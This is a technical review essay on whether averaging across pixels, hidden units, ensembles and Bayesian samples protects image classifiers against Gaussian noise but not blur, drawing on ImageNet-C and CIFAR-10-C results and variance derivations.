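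The stripe filter is a misleading model of a photo classifier because its decision boundary is much farther from the image. A change aligned with the filter needs a length of 32/8 = 4 to bring the sum to zero, which is eight times the noise's standard deviation of 0.5. With 6,400 striped pixels it would need a length of 40, because every extra pixel adds evidence for the stripes. Averaging over pixels protects a classifier only if its margin grows with the number of pixels in this way. The panda photograph has well over 100,000 values, but its distance to "miniature poodle" is only about 0.2. If that boundary stayed flat, Gaussian noise at the highest ImageNet-C severity, σ = 0.38, would move the image across it in roughly a quarter to a third of draws before clipping.

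### Correlated noise and noise that depends on the image

The √d result assumes that no direction is more likely than any other, and real noise often violates this. Franceschi and colleagues worked out the case of Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, the table of variances and covariances between pixels. With the total variance scaled to 1, they replace √d by

‖w‖/√(wᵀΣw).

For a network, w is the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary at the point nearest the input. Independent noise of equal strength in every pixel again gives a factor of √d. Noise concentrated in the direction of w gives a smaller factor, so it takes less noise to change the network's answer.

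Correlations between pixels can change how far noise moves the stripe filter's sum, even if the mean and standard deviation at each pixel stay the same. Suppose the noise still has zero mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 at each pixel, but all pixels in a row share one draw, as in the row noise of some cameras in dim light. Each row has four weights of +1 and four of −1, so the noise cancels exactly and the sum stays at 32. If all pixels in a column share one draw instead, the noise lines up with the stripes and moves the sum by about 11, nearly three times as far as independent noise.

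Noise that depends on the image's content need not do extra harm. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs. VGG-19 mostly tolerated noise between half and twice √d times the distance to the boundary, as their theory predicted for typical weights. In photographs with many white pixels the network sometimes tolerated more, possibly because white pixels are common in backgrounds.

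The researchers also tested quantisation, which rounds pixel values to a few allowed levels. Most photographs kept their label with 3 bits per value, or eight levels, in line with the √d estimate. The rounding error depends on the image, as the corruption difference of a blur does, but it acts much like a random direction. However, the researchers used dithering, which scatters rounding errors and makes them more like noise.

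### Whether these results apply to blur

The √d result does not cover blur, because its proof assumes a random direction that doesn't depend on the image or the network. Blur still isn't necessarily close to the worst case, since the direction in which it changes the image can be perpendicular to the weights, as it is for the unit that adds up all 64 pixels.

If the weights are unrelated to the image, blur should move the sum no more than noise does. For example, if each of the 64 pixels gets a weight of +1 or −1 by coin toss, the horizontal blur and the noise each move the sum by about 4. Any larger effect from blur therefore depends on training. Trained filters often match patterns in photographs, and blur weakens those patterns, so δ plausibly lines up with the weights of some units. It may not line up with the directions that change the final answer.

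In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) prove lower bounds on how often changes confined to a few chosen directions, or even one, can fool a two-class network. The bounds depend on the network's margin, meaning its output divided by the length of its gradient, and on how well the chosen directions line up with the gradients, so one would have to measure both. The gradient is the direction in which the output changes fastest, and for a single weighted sum it is w. Godfrey and colleagues likewise warn that particular sets of directions can be more dangerous than random ones.

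*Robustness of classifiers* includes one demonstration with structured patterns. Its attack could combine only copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, but still found an invisible change that made a network output "Pineapple". However, the attack searched through hundreds of such patterns for the best combination, whereas blurring an image produces a single δ that nobody has optimised.

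Even a known angle might not be enough, since the decision boundary may not be flat in the direction of a blur. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, shows several slices through one network's decision boundary near the same image. The boundary is far from the image in a slice along two random directions, but close and strongly curved in some other slices.

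Comparing blur and noise of equal length is a more direct test. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports the length of δ for each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, and the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on clean images. The network classified 95.1% of clean test images correctly. The table shows averages over the five severities.

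| Corruption | Average length of δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 4.0 | 47.1% |
| Motion blur | 3.9 | 79.1% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 5.3 | 56.6% |
| Fog | 6.8 | 88.5% |
| Brightness | 7.1 | 93.3% |

Gaussian noise and motion blur have almost the same length at each severity, but noise lowered the network's accuracy by 48 percentage points and motion blur by only 16. If motion blur were generally well aligned with the directions that change the answer, it should have lowered accuracy more than noise did. This result comes from one network on very small images, and changes of this length may go well beyond the region where the boundary is flat. Still, it is strong evidence that motion blur is not close to the worst-case change of its size. In an example from Ford and colleagues, an attack on another CIFAR-10 network needed a change of length 0.159, about a twenty-fifth of the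 average motion blur here.

The brightness change did hardly any harm, although its δ is nearly twice as long as that of the noise and has the same sign almost everywhere, so its pixel changes do not cancel each other. Filters whose weights sum to zero, such as the stripe filter, do not respond to a uniform shift. A systematic change accumulates in a weighted sum only if it resembles the weights.

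Kireev and colleagues also used LPIPS to compare the corruptions. LPIPS measures the distance between images using the activations inside a trained network (here VGG) instead of raw pixel values. At every severity except the mildest, Gaussian noise produced a larger distance than motion blur, with 0.359 for noise and 0.211 for blur at severity 5. So although the two corruptions change the pixels by similar amounts, the noise changes the network's hidden units more.

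## Whether averaging across hidden units cancels a corruption

After one weighted sum, independent pixel noise still leaves an error of about σ‖w‖. The averaging argument relies on a second round of cancellation. If later layers average the outputs of a layer's hundreds or thousands of hidden units, the remaining errors might cancel too, depending on whether they are separate or shared across units.

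### Noise inside the units and noise in the image

If N units have independent random errors, each with mean zero and variance v, the sum of the errors has variance Nv. Averaging divides the sum by N and its variance by N², which leaves v/N. With 1,000 units, the standard deviation of the average error is 1/√1000, or about 3%, of a single unit's.

In *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, Semenova, Porte and colleagues (2019) modelled networks built from physical parts such as lasers, in which every unit adds its own noise. Their example has two hidden layers of 200 units, and each unit receives the average of the previous layer. When the noise was independent, the output's signal-to-noise ratio stayed above half that of a single noisy unit, even though more than 400 units added noise. Noise that was the same for all units in a layer did much more damage, because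 averaging 200 identical errors leaves the error unchanged. Semenova and colleagues also point out that noise from the first layer spreads through the whole network and so acts as shared noise.

Noise in an image enters even earlier. The network receives one noisy picture, and every first-layer unit that covers a given pixel receives the same error there. If the noise is ε, unit i's sum changes by wᵢ·ε and unit j's by wⱼ·ε. For independent pixel noise with standard deviation σ, the covariance of the two changes is σ²wᵢ·wⱼ, so their correlation is

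ρᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖),

the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors. Two units that cover different pixels have a correlation of 0, and two units with the same weights have a correlation of 1. Units that cover the same pixels can also be uncorrelated, if the products of their weights add up to zero.

Suppose now that each unit's error has variance v and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the average then contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

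(1/N²)[Nv + N(N − 1)ρv] = v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

The textbook chapter *Random Forests* uses this formula to explain why averaging many decision trees helps only to the extent that the trees differ. As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the first. The table gives the standard deviation of the average as a fraction of a single unit's standard deviation.

| Correlation ρ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N without limit |
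|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

At ρ = 0.1, averaging a thousand units cancels a corruption about as well as averaging ten independent ones, and a million would do hardly any better. Negative correlations would cancel more than independence does, but the units in a large group cannot all be negatively correlated by much. The worked solution *Ex. 15.1* gives −1/(N − 1) as the lowest possible value of a common ρ, which is about −0.001 for 1,000 units.

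### Why smaller noise may not help

Averaging can shrink the signal along with the noise, so a low correlation isn't enough to show that averaging helps. Before the nonlinear function, the average of N weighted sums is a weighted sum of the pixels, whose weights w̄ are the average of the units' weights. Leaving out the biases, its clean value is w̄·x, and the noise changes it by about σ‖w̄‖. Averaging over units at this stage is therefore a way of averaging over pixels.

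The stripe filter from the previous section has 64 weights of +1 or −1, a clean sum of 32 and, for σ = 0.5, a noise of about 4. If 64 units each read one pixel instead, with the same weights, their errors are independent and averaging reduces the noise from 0.5 to 0.0625. But the average clean response is 0.5, so the signal is still eight times the noise, as it was for the single filter.

Averaging across units also fails to improve the signal relative to the noise when the weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) analyses fully connected networks with random weights and n units per layer, where the covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n. In the first layer these covariances are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel, and the noise in a plain average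 over N units shrinks by a factor of about √N. The clean response shrinks by about the same factor, because with random weights the responses to the picture vary in sign across units just as the responses to the noise do. The paper's inputs are pure Gaussian noise rather than photographs with noise added.

Adding hidden units cannot reduce the error rate below a limit set by the noise in the image. Suppose a network has to tell the 8 × 8 striped image from a plain grey one, each equally likely, under unclipped, independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. The stripe filter's sum averages 32 for the stripes and 0 for the grey, with a standard deviation of 4. A threshold at 16 therefore fails only when the noise exceeds four standard deviations in the wrong direction, about once in 30,000 pictures. No other rule has a lower error rate for these two known images. Even a network with a million hidden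 units cannot do better, because it works from the same 64 noisy pixel values.

Neuroscientists have studied the same limit in brains. In *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations*, Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget (2015) simulated neurons of the primary visual cortex that extract the orientation of a pattern from a noisy image. The noise in the image was enough to create correlated noise across the neurons, and the information in the population levelled off as the population grew. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) also stresses that a population much larger than its set of inputs has to be redundant.

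Shared noise doesn't always impose a limit, because later layers can subtract it instead of just averaging across units. *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* (2022) adds a "ghost neuron" that receives no input and carries only the noise common to its layer. With a suitable negative weight, this neuron removes the shared noise completely but adds some independent noise. According to *Information-limiting correlations* (2014), correlations limit information only if they look like a change in the signal itself.

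Researchers dispute how much this matters in real brains. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* predicted that tens of thousands of neurons in the mouse visual cortex hold 95% of the information about a stimulus's direction of motion, so further neurons add little. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of about 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in each of five mice. They found that the shared noise slows the growth of information as neurons are added, but isn't aligned with the signal closely enough to stop it. They accept, however, that the information available in the retina sets an upper limit.

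A classifier could subtract the row noise of a dim camera, since a few pixels known to be black would reveal each row's error. It cannot subtract noise that is independent and Gaussian at every pixel, because the part of that noise along w is independent of the parts in all perpendicular directions, so no other unit contains information for estimating it.

### Pooling over positions

Premise 2 is more plausible for convolution. When a network applies one filter at two positions that do not overlap, the outputs depend on different pixels, so independent pixel noise produces independent errors. DSPRelated's *Sample Mean Variance* derives the standard result that the average of M independent samples has 1/M the variance of a single sample. Average pooling over M separate patches therefore divides the noise's standard deviation by √M.

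A 5 × 5 filter applied to a 32 × 32 grey image gives 28 × 28 = 784 units, but only 36 patches fit in the image without overlapping. If all 25 weights are equal, averaging the 784 responses reduces the noise about as much as averaging 35 independent ones. The overlap is greater in deeper layers because each unit depends on a larger area of the image.

For averaging to reduce noise without also weakening the signal, the clean responses must also agree across positions, as they do for stripes or grass. A cat's eye fills only a small part of a photograph, so averaging over the whole picture dilutes the response to it along with the noise. Averaging over positions offers no comparable gain against blur. A uniform blur weakens a repeating pattern in the same way at every position, so the average falls by as much as each response does.

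### How a rectifier turns noise into a shift

So far the noise has kept its mean of zero. A ReLU changes that, because it passes upward errors and cuts off downward ones. If a unit's clean sum is μ and the noise in the sum is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the average output is

μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024), which gives the formula, credits it to Frey and Hinton (1999). For μ = 0 it comes to s/√(2π), or 0.40s, although the clean output is 0.

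| Clean sum | Clean output | Average output under noise | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2s | 0 | 0.01s | +0.01s |
| −s | 0 | 0.08s | +0.08s |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40s | +0.40s |
| s | s | 1.08s | +0.08s |
| 2s | 2s | 2.01s | +0.01s |

Noise always shifts a unit's average output upward, so the shifts of different units do not cancel when averaged. The shift is largest for units near their threshold. For example, the three-pixel edge detector with weights 1, 0 and −1 should output 0 on a flat grey patch. Gaussian noise at severity 3 (σ = 0.18) gives the detector's weighted sum a standard deviation of 0.18 × √2 ≈ 0.25, which raises its average output to 0.10. The strong edge in the earlier example, from 200 down to 40 on the 255-step scale, produces 0.63, so the noise adds an average response about a sixth as large across the flat area.

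Averaging over more units or positions makes this false response steadier but not smaller. Over 36 separate flat patches, the average output is 0.40s, with a random spread of about 0.10s. Max pooling increases the shift. The highest of four independent outputs, each with a clean value of 0, averages 1.05s.

Later layers can still cancel the shift by subtraction. The mirror-image detector, with weights −1, 0 and 1, shifts up by the same 0.10 on the flat patch. If a later unit subtracts one output from the other, its result doesn't shift on average. If it adds them to measure the total amount of edge, its result shifts up by 0.20. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives the exact mean and variance of the output for a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer and Gaussian input. The mean is the weighted sum of the units' average outputs plus a constant,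 so the noise shifts the network's average output unless the units' weighted shifts sum to zero.

Some analyses leave out this effect because they replace the network with a linear approximation around the clean input. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) uses this approximation for the leaky ReLU, which scales down negative sums instead of setting them to zero, and finds that the average noisy output equals the clean output. This result holds when the noise is too small to push many units across zero, so we can infer little from it about the noise levels in ImageNet-C.

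The ReLU also changes the correlations between units. If two units each have a clean sum of 0 and their noise has a correlation of 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.08 after the ReLU, which slightly helps averaging. But the correlation between a unit and its mirror image goes from −1 to about −0.47, so errors that would have cancelled completely now cancel only partly.

### What blur does to a group of units

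Blurring an image x with kernel k changes unit i's sum by wᵢ·(k∗x − x), so it changes the average over N units by w̄·(k∗x − x), where w̄ is the mean of their weight vectors. This change does not shrink merely because N grows. Under the four-pixel horizontal blur, the sums of a thousand copies of the stripe filter all fall from 32 to 0, and so does their average. Averaging these copies doesn't reduce the error from noise either, because each copy has the same error of about 4.

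Shifts of opposite sign can cancel. The blur lowers the stripe filter's sum from 32 to 0, and it raises the sum of a filter with every weight negated from −32 to 0. The two sums average 0 for every image, blurred or not, so the average carries no information about the stripes. A ReLU removes the upward shift by setting the −32 to 0. The two units then output 32 and 0 on the clean image and 0 and 0 on the blurred one, so their average falls from 16 to 0.

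Blur can also raise a rectified output. The five-pixel blur reverses the light and dark stripes, and with wrap-around edges the mirror filter's output rises from 0 to 6.4. In most photographs, such reversals matter less than the weakening of the image's own pattern, because blur subtracts part of that pattern. The outputs of units that respond strongly to fine detail in the clean picture therefore tend to fall together.

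The direction of the blur determines which units shift. A horizontal blur barely changes the response of a horizontal edge detector, because it mixes pixels of equal brightness along a straight horizontal edge. It weakens the responses of diagonal detectors more, and those of vertical detectors most. In a layer with equal numbers of all these detectors, the average response falls less than the vertical detectors' responses do. Its relative loss is the same with 4 units as with 4,000 if the mix of detectors stays the same. The network may still recognise the object from the unaffected units, but only because the blur left their information intact, not because errors cancelled.

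With the coin-toss weights of the previous section, which are independent of the image, blur shifts a typical weighted sum no further than noise does. Under both corruptions, the shifts have random signs from unit to unit, so averaging over N units shrinks the typical shift by a factor of √N. If averaging cancels blur less than it cancels noise, the difference must come from what the units have learned.

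Experiments on trained networks suggest that the shifts follow a common pattern. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, trained a small network on pictures of clothing while adding noise to its hidden units. When the noise had the same correlations between units that motion blur produces, accuracy on strongly blurred pictures was 64%, compared with 29% when it matched only the variance that blur produces in each unit. However, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found that training a ResNet-18 to spread class information over more units improved its accuracy on all 15 corruptions they tested, including blur. This gives some support to the idea that spreading information dilutes a corruption. But their training changed what the units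 respond to, whereas the averaging argument depends only on how many units there are.

### What theories of network width assume

Theories about wide networks seem to give conflicting answers on noise, mostly because they cover different kinds of noise. The closest result to the present question is in *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which bounds the average change in a network's output when the input moves to a random point in a small ball around it. As the width increases, the bound first rises, then falls, and finally levels off at a constant. For a common choice of initial weights, the constant is proportional to √(o/d), for o outputs and d inputs, so the bound stays above zero even in this favourable setting. The result covers fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values during training. It also uses a linear approximation,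 which leaves out the rectifier's shift.

The effect of width on noise depends on how the weights scale with width. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) gives a formula for random ReLU networks whose weights have a variance of 1. Each hidden layer of H units multiplies the noise variance by H/2, so doubling the width of three hidden layers makes the noise variance eight times as large. If the weights instead have a variance of 2/H, as in a standard initialisation, the factor becomes 1 and width has no effect. Neither case shows the 1/N decline that the averaging argument depends on.

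*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) argues from theory and tests on CIFAR-10 that wider networks are less stable, but it studies adversarial changes, which are chosen so that they do not cancel. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that wider networks are more stable when random noise is added to their weights. The total size of that noise is fixed, so each weight in a wider network receives less of it, whereas widening a network does not reduce the noise in a photograph.

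The most favourable evidence for averaging concerns clean images. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found that when the last hidden layer is wide enough, its units tend to split into groups that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) later tested random subsets of these units in layers of 512 and 1,024. The error due to using only a subset fell as one over the square root of the number of units in it, as it would for independent estimates. But this noise consists of differences between units that arose in training. Averaging can remove those differences and still leave the error that all the groups share when the image itself is noisy.

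### Bias and variance in one expression

For noise and blur alike, one can write the mean squared change in the average of N units as

b̄² + v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

Here b̄ is the average systematic shift of the units, v is the variance of one unit's random change, and ρ is the correlation between units. Ueda and Nakano published this decomposition in 1996 for averages of several predictors. *DICE* (2021), a study of ensembles, writes it as squared bias, plus variance divided by the number of members, plus a covariance term.

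*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) emphasises that the bias in the formula is that of the average. If one unit shifts by −2 and another by +2, each has a squared bias of 4, but b̄ is 0. Opposite shifts under blur therefore reduce b̄, but adding more units in the same proportions does not reduce it.

| Cause of the change | Systematic shift b̄ | Random part | What more units remove |
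|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise inside each unit, before any ReLU | 0 | Independent | Almost everything |
| Pixel noise, before the ReLU | 0 | Partly shared | The unshared part |
| Pixel noise, after the ReLU | Upward, 0.40s at a clean sum of 0 | Partly shared | The unshared part |
| Blur with a fixed kernel, before the ReLU | w̄·(k∗x − x) | None | Nothing, if the mix of units stays the same |

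As an example of the third row, if units have a clean sum of 0 and a noise correlation of 0.1 before the ReLU, the root-mean-square change is 0.71s for one unit and 0.43s for the average of 1,000. About 86% of the mean squared change in that average comes from the ReLU's systematic shift, and nearly all the rest is noise shared across units. When blur has a random direction, the kernel varies from picture to picture, so v is no longer zero. Averaging more units does not cancel the effect of the blur's direction, because every unit receives the same blur.

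Premise 2 therefore holds only for the term (1 − ρ)v/N, the part of the noise that units do not share. As Premise 3 states, averaging gives no general protection against blur, but it does not remove the shared noise or the rectifier's shift either. The premises do not establish that blur leaves more error after averaging, because the expression does not determine whether b̄² under blur is larger than b̄² + ρv under noise.

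For a single photograph, the pixel change δ is fixed whether it comes from noise or blur, so its effect can't be divided into bias and variance. In both cases the average of the hidden units' sums changes by w̄·δ, where w̄ is the units' average weight vector. A noise pattern that happens to line up with w̄ shifts this average as much as a blur of the same size that lines up equally well.

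## Experiments with wider networks, ensembles and injected noise

If averaging cancels zero-mean noise but not blur, more averaging should help more against noise than against blur. Researchers have added averaging by giving a network more units, by combining the predictions of several networks, and by exposing hidden units to many random draws of noise during training. Few of these experiments were designed to compare noise with blur, and most changed something else along with the amount of averaging.

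### Larger networks

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared smaller and larger versions of two network families on ImageNet-C. To calculate their main measure, the Corruption Error, they summed a network's error on one corruption over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean over the 15 corruptions is 100 for AlexNet, and lower is better. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only the extra errors that corruptions cause.

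| Network | Error on clean images | Mean Corruption Error | Relative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The larger version did better in both families, and its relative score also fell, so higher clean accuracy does not explain the whole gain. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that more redundancy and capacity make large networks more stable, but they did not measure redundancy. The numbers in the names count layers, so the larger networks are deeper, and any effect of width is mixed with an effect of depth. Design also matters, since DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower Corruption Error.

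These averages also do not show whether size helps more against noise than against blur, but comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 gives a rough check. ResNet-50's Corruption Error was about seven points lower on average for both the three noise corruptions and the four blurs. Relative Corruption Error was nearly the same for the two networks in both groups. In this pair, then, the larger network gained mainly from its better clean accuracy and had no special advantage against noise.

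Multiscale networks come closer to what the averaging argument predicts. A Multigrid network processes the image at several resolutions in every layer and combines coarse and fine features throughout. Its clean error was 24.6%, slightly worse than ResNet-50's, but its mean Corruption Error was lower, at 73.3, and it did clearly better on noisy images. Hendrycks and Dietterich think that computing high-level features alongside fine detail helps the network suppress pixel noise. Since a coarse grid combines neighbouring pixels, the result fits averaging over pixels better than averaging over units. Using several scales is not enough by itself, however, because MSDNet, another multiscale design, had the same clean error and a similar mean Corruption Error of 73.6 but did noticeably worse than the Multigrid network on noise.

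*Streaming Networks* (Tarasenko and Takahashi, 2019) tests width more directly. It compares a small convolutional network, widened to five times as many filters in every layer, with a network that has the same number of filters divided into five separate streams. Each stream receives only the pixel values in one brightness range, such as 0.2 to 0.4. The noise set between 10% and 90% of the pixels to zero. On CIFAR-10, the wide network was more accurate on clean images, but the five-stream network was more accurate at every noise level above 10%.

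The number of filters therefore did not determine how well a network resisted this noise. One possible reason is that overwriting a pixel value changes the input of at most two of the five streams, whereas in the wide network it affects every first-layer filter that covers the pixel. The streams' errors would then be less widely shared, as averaging requires. The streams also differ from the wide network in what they can learn, so the experiment does not isolate this effect. The noise can only darken pixels, so its mean is not zero, and the experiment did not include blur.

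Newer and much larger models show no uniform effect of size either. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images, and DINO v2, which Meta trained on images alone. Both turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for classification. For each picture, the researchers applied one corruption at several strengths and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing all the resulting embeddings. A larger radius means a less stable model.

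The larger of the two CLIP transformers had a larger average radius, meaning it was less stable, for all nine corruptions, including Gaussian noise. In the DINO v2 family, the larger model was more stable. If extra units reliably cancelled zero-mean noise, the larger CLIP transformer should have been more stable at least under Gaussian noise. However, the two CLIP transformers also cut the image into patches of different sizes, so the difference in stability may not be due to model size alone.

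An embedding can become less stable without causing more wrong answers, because a classifier can tolerate some movement. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that larger CLIP models generally had lower failure rates on ImageNet-C. Its most controlled comparison is between two ordinary vision transformers with the same training data, patch size and image resolution. The average failure rate was 26.9% for the smaller model and 23.5% for the larger one. Training one large CLIP design on more images lowered the rate by a similar amount, from 28.9% to 24.9%. Comparing models that differ in both size and training data therefore reveals little about averaging. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests gradual changes such as a shift towards a painted style, also found larger models more robust, but attributed part of the gain to their higher accuracy on ordinary images.

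### Ensembles of separately trained networks

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that start from different random weights. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between the networks. But every network receives the same noisy or blurred image, so averaging does not remove errors that the corruption causes in all of them, just as averaging across hidden units does not remove errors that the units share.

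Averaging a single network's predictions over several views of a picture takes less computation than training an ensemble. Hendrycks and Dietterich took five crops of each image, four from the corners and one from the centre, added their mirror images, and averaged ResNet-50's ten predictions. Accuracy rose, but no more on corrupted images than on clean ones. Overlapping crops share much of the same noise, and all the crops of a blurred picture are blurred, so the test is weak evidence of how well independent noise would cancel.

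Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether ensembles handle unfamiliar images better than their higher accuracy on ordinary test images would predict. They trained five copies each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and built ensembles from four copies at a time. For comparison, they used 137 single CIFAR-10 networks and 78 single ImageNet networks. When the single networks' accuracy on unfamiliar images is plotted against their accuracy on ordinary ones, most points lie near a straight line. An ensemble with additional robustness would lie above that line.

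The ensembles were more accurate than their members on unfamiliar images, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on clean images predicted. This was also true of ensembles that mixed different network designs.

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single, wider network. The two had nearly the same Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer) on both the usual CIFAR-10 test images and a newly collected set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and their gains had a correlation of 0.81 on the usual set and 0.76 on the new one. Averaging four networks and widening one seem to bring much the same benefit. However, the new set consists of clean photographs, so this comparison does not show that either method cancels pixel noise.

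*Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025), which injects noise to build ensembles faster, reports higher accuracy than a single network at every corruption severity in CIFAR-10-C and about the same accuracy as a standard ensemble. The results pool all corruption types at each severity, so they don't show whether the gain was larger for noise than for blur.

### Averaging over many possible sets of weights

A Bayesian model average takes the idea of an ensemble further. Ordinary training looks for one good set of weights. The Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over weights, called the prior, which is chosen before training. It then draws many sets of weights that are plausible given both the prior and the training images, and averages their predictions. One might expect this average to be especially robust because it does not rely on any single network.

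In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that averaging networks can reduce accuracy on corrupted images. They sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but needs so much computation that even small networks took hours on eight processors. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian average of ResNet-20 networks beat a single conventionally trained network by more than five percentage points. On the most heavily pixelated images, the average reached 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for the single network.

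Their explanation starts with pixels that never vary, such as the corners of MNIST images, which are black in every training image. A weight attached to a corner pixel is always multiplied by zero during training, so the training images contain no information about it, and the Bayesian method draws it at random from the prior. Conventional training includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes the same weight towards zero. This difference affects the network's output only when the corner pixels are not black, as happens when noise is added.

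Suppose a hidden unit is connected to 100 such pixels. In the fully connected MNIST network, the prior gave each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, so noise with standard deviation σ changes the unit's sum by a random amount of about 0.1σ × √100 = σ. In the conventional network, these weights are near zero, so the same noise adds almost nothing. Both networks have the same number of units, and only the weights differ.

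When the method averages over many networks with ReLUs, the average prediction generally still depends on the corner pixels, even though the random weights have zero mean, because the nonlinearity again turns a zero-mean change into a systematic one. In a purely linear model, the effects of these weights would average out. Izmailov and colleagues prove that for Bayesian linear regression the averaged prediction equals that of the single best fit.

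The problem extends beyond black corners to any case where some weighted sum of the pixels is constant across the training images, because the data then leave one direction of the weights undetermined. In convolutional networks, the same applies to the small patches that a filter covers. To test this, the researchers added Gaussian noise to MNIST images only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This noise reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but hardly affected the conventional network. When the noise was added along the 50 directions of greatest variation instead, the two were about equally robust. A new prior that keeps weights small in the low-variation directions raised the convolutional Bayesian network's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, which supports the explanation.

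One of their checks measures the accuracy of the fully connected MNIST network for different numbers of sampled networks. This varies the amount of averaging while keeping the network design, training data and corrupted images the same.

| Test images | 10 networks | 100 networks | 1,200 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Impulse noise | 85.3% | 90.7% | 91.3% |
| Motion blur | 81.6% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
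| Brightness | 23.7% | 22.3% | 23.4% |

Going from 10 to 1,200 networks removed about 41% of the errors under impulse noise but only about 6% under motion blur. This appears to fit the averaging argument, but all the networks received the same noisy images, so averaging cannot have cancelled the noise itself. It cancelled differences in how the networks responded to the noise. The gain was plausibly larger under impulse noise because it turns some of the always-black pixels white, where each network has its own random weights, while motion blur leaves most of the black border black. Impulse noise also does not have zero mean on black pixels. The gain had levelled off by 500 networks, at an error of nearly 9%.

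Under strong Gaussian noise, the Bayesian average reached 43.2%, compared with 70.6% for a single conventional network. Under motion blur, the gap was much smaller, 82.1% against 86.7%. This is the opposite of what the averaging argument predicts, which is that averaging should do better relative to a single network under Gaussian noise than under motion blur.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested ensembles of ten conventionally trained networks, which beat the Bayesian averages on most corruptions, so the Bayesian results do not imply that ordinary ensembles are fragile. The conventionally trained networks all have small weights in the undetermined directions, which leaves little random response to average away. These experiments, on small networks and simple images, show that averaging over networks does not automatically protect against noise. They do not measure how much zero-mean noise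 cancels inside a conventionally trained classifier.

### Why fog and brightness break the convolutional Bayesian network

Fog and brightness caused a different failure. On MNIST, fog raises the average input by 0.89 standard deviations and brightness raises it by 1.44. The convolutional Bayesian network with one of the priors did no better than random guessing on both corruptions, while the ensemble of ten conventional networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

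For a simplified corruption that adds the same constant c to every pixel, the response of a filter with weights w changes by

c × (sum of the filter's weights)

at every position, apart from the borders. If the sum is zero, nothing changes. If it is not, the whole activation map moves up or down together. A large enough downward shift makes every value negative, and the ReLU then sets the entire map to zero, erasing whatever the filter had detected.

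The first layer of this network has six filters of 5 × 5 pixels. If a filter's 25 weights were independent draws from the network's Gaussian prior, with standard deviation 0.1, their sum would typically be about 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 in magnitude. A brightness shift of 1.44 would then change the filter's response by about 0.72 at all 784 positions, so averaging over positions would not reduce the change.

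Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation with a prior that favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. This prior improved accuracy substantially under fog and brightness corruptions but did not help against Gaussian noise. The prior that had helped against noise did little for fog and brightness.

This result is the clearest example of premise 3, that averaging does not cancel systematic changes. But it does not show that fog or brightness is harmful in general, since the conventionally trained ResNet-18 in the earlier comparison lost less than two points to brightness on CIFAR-10-C.

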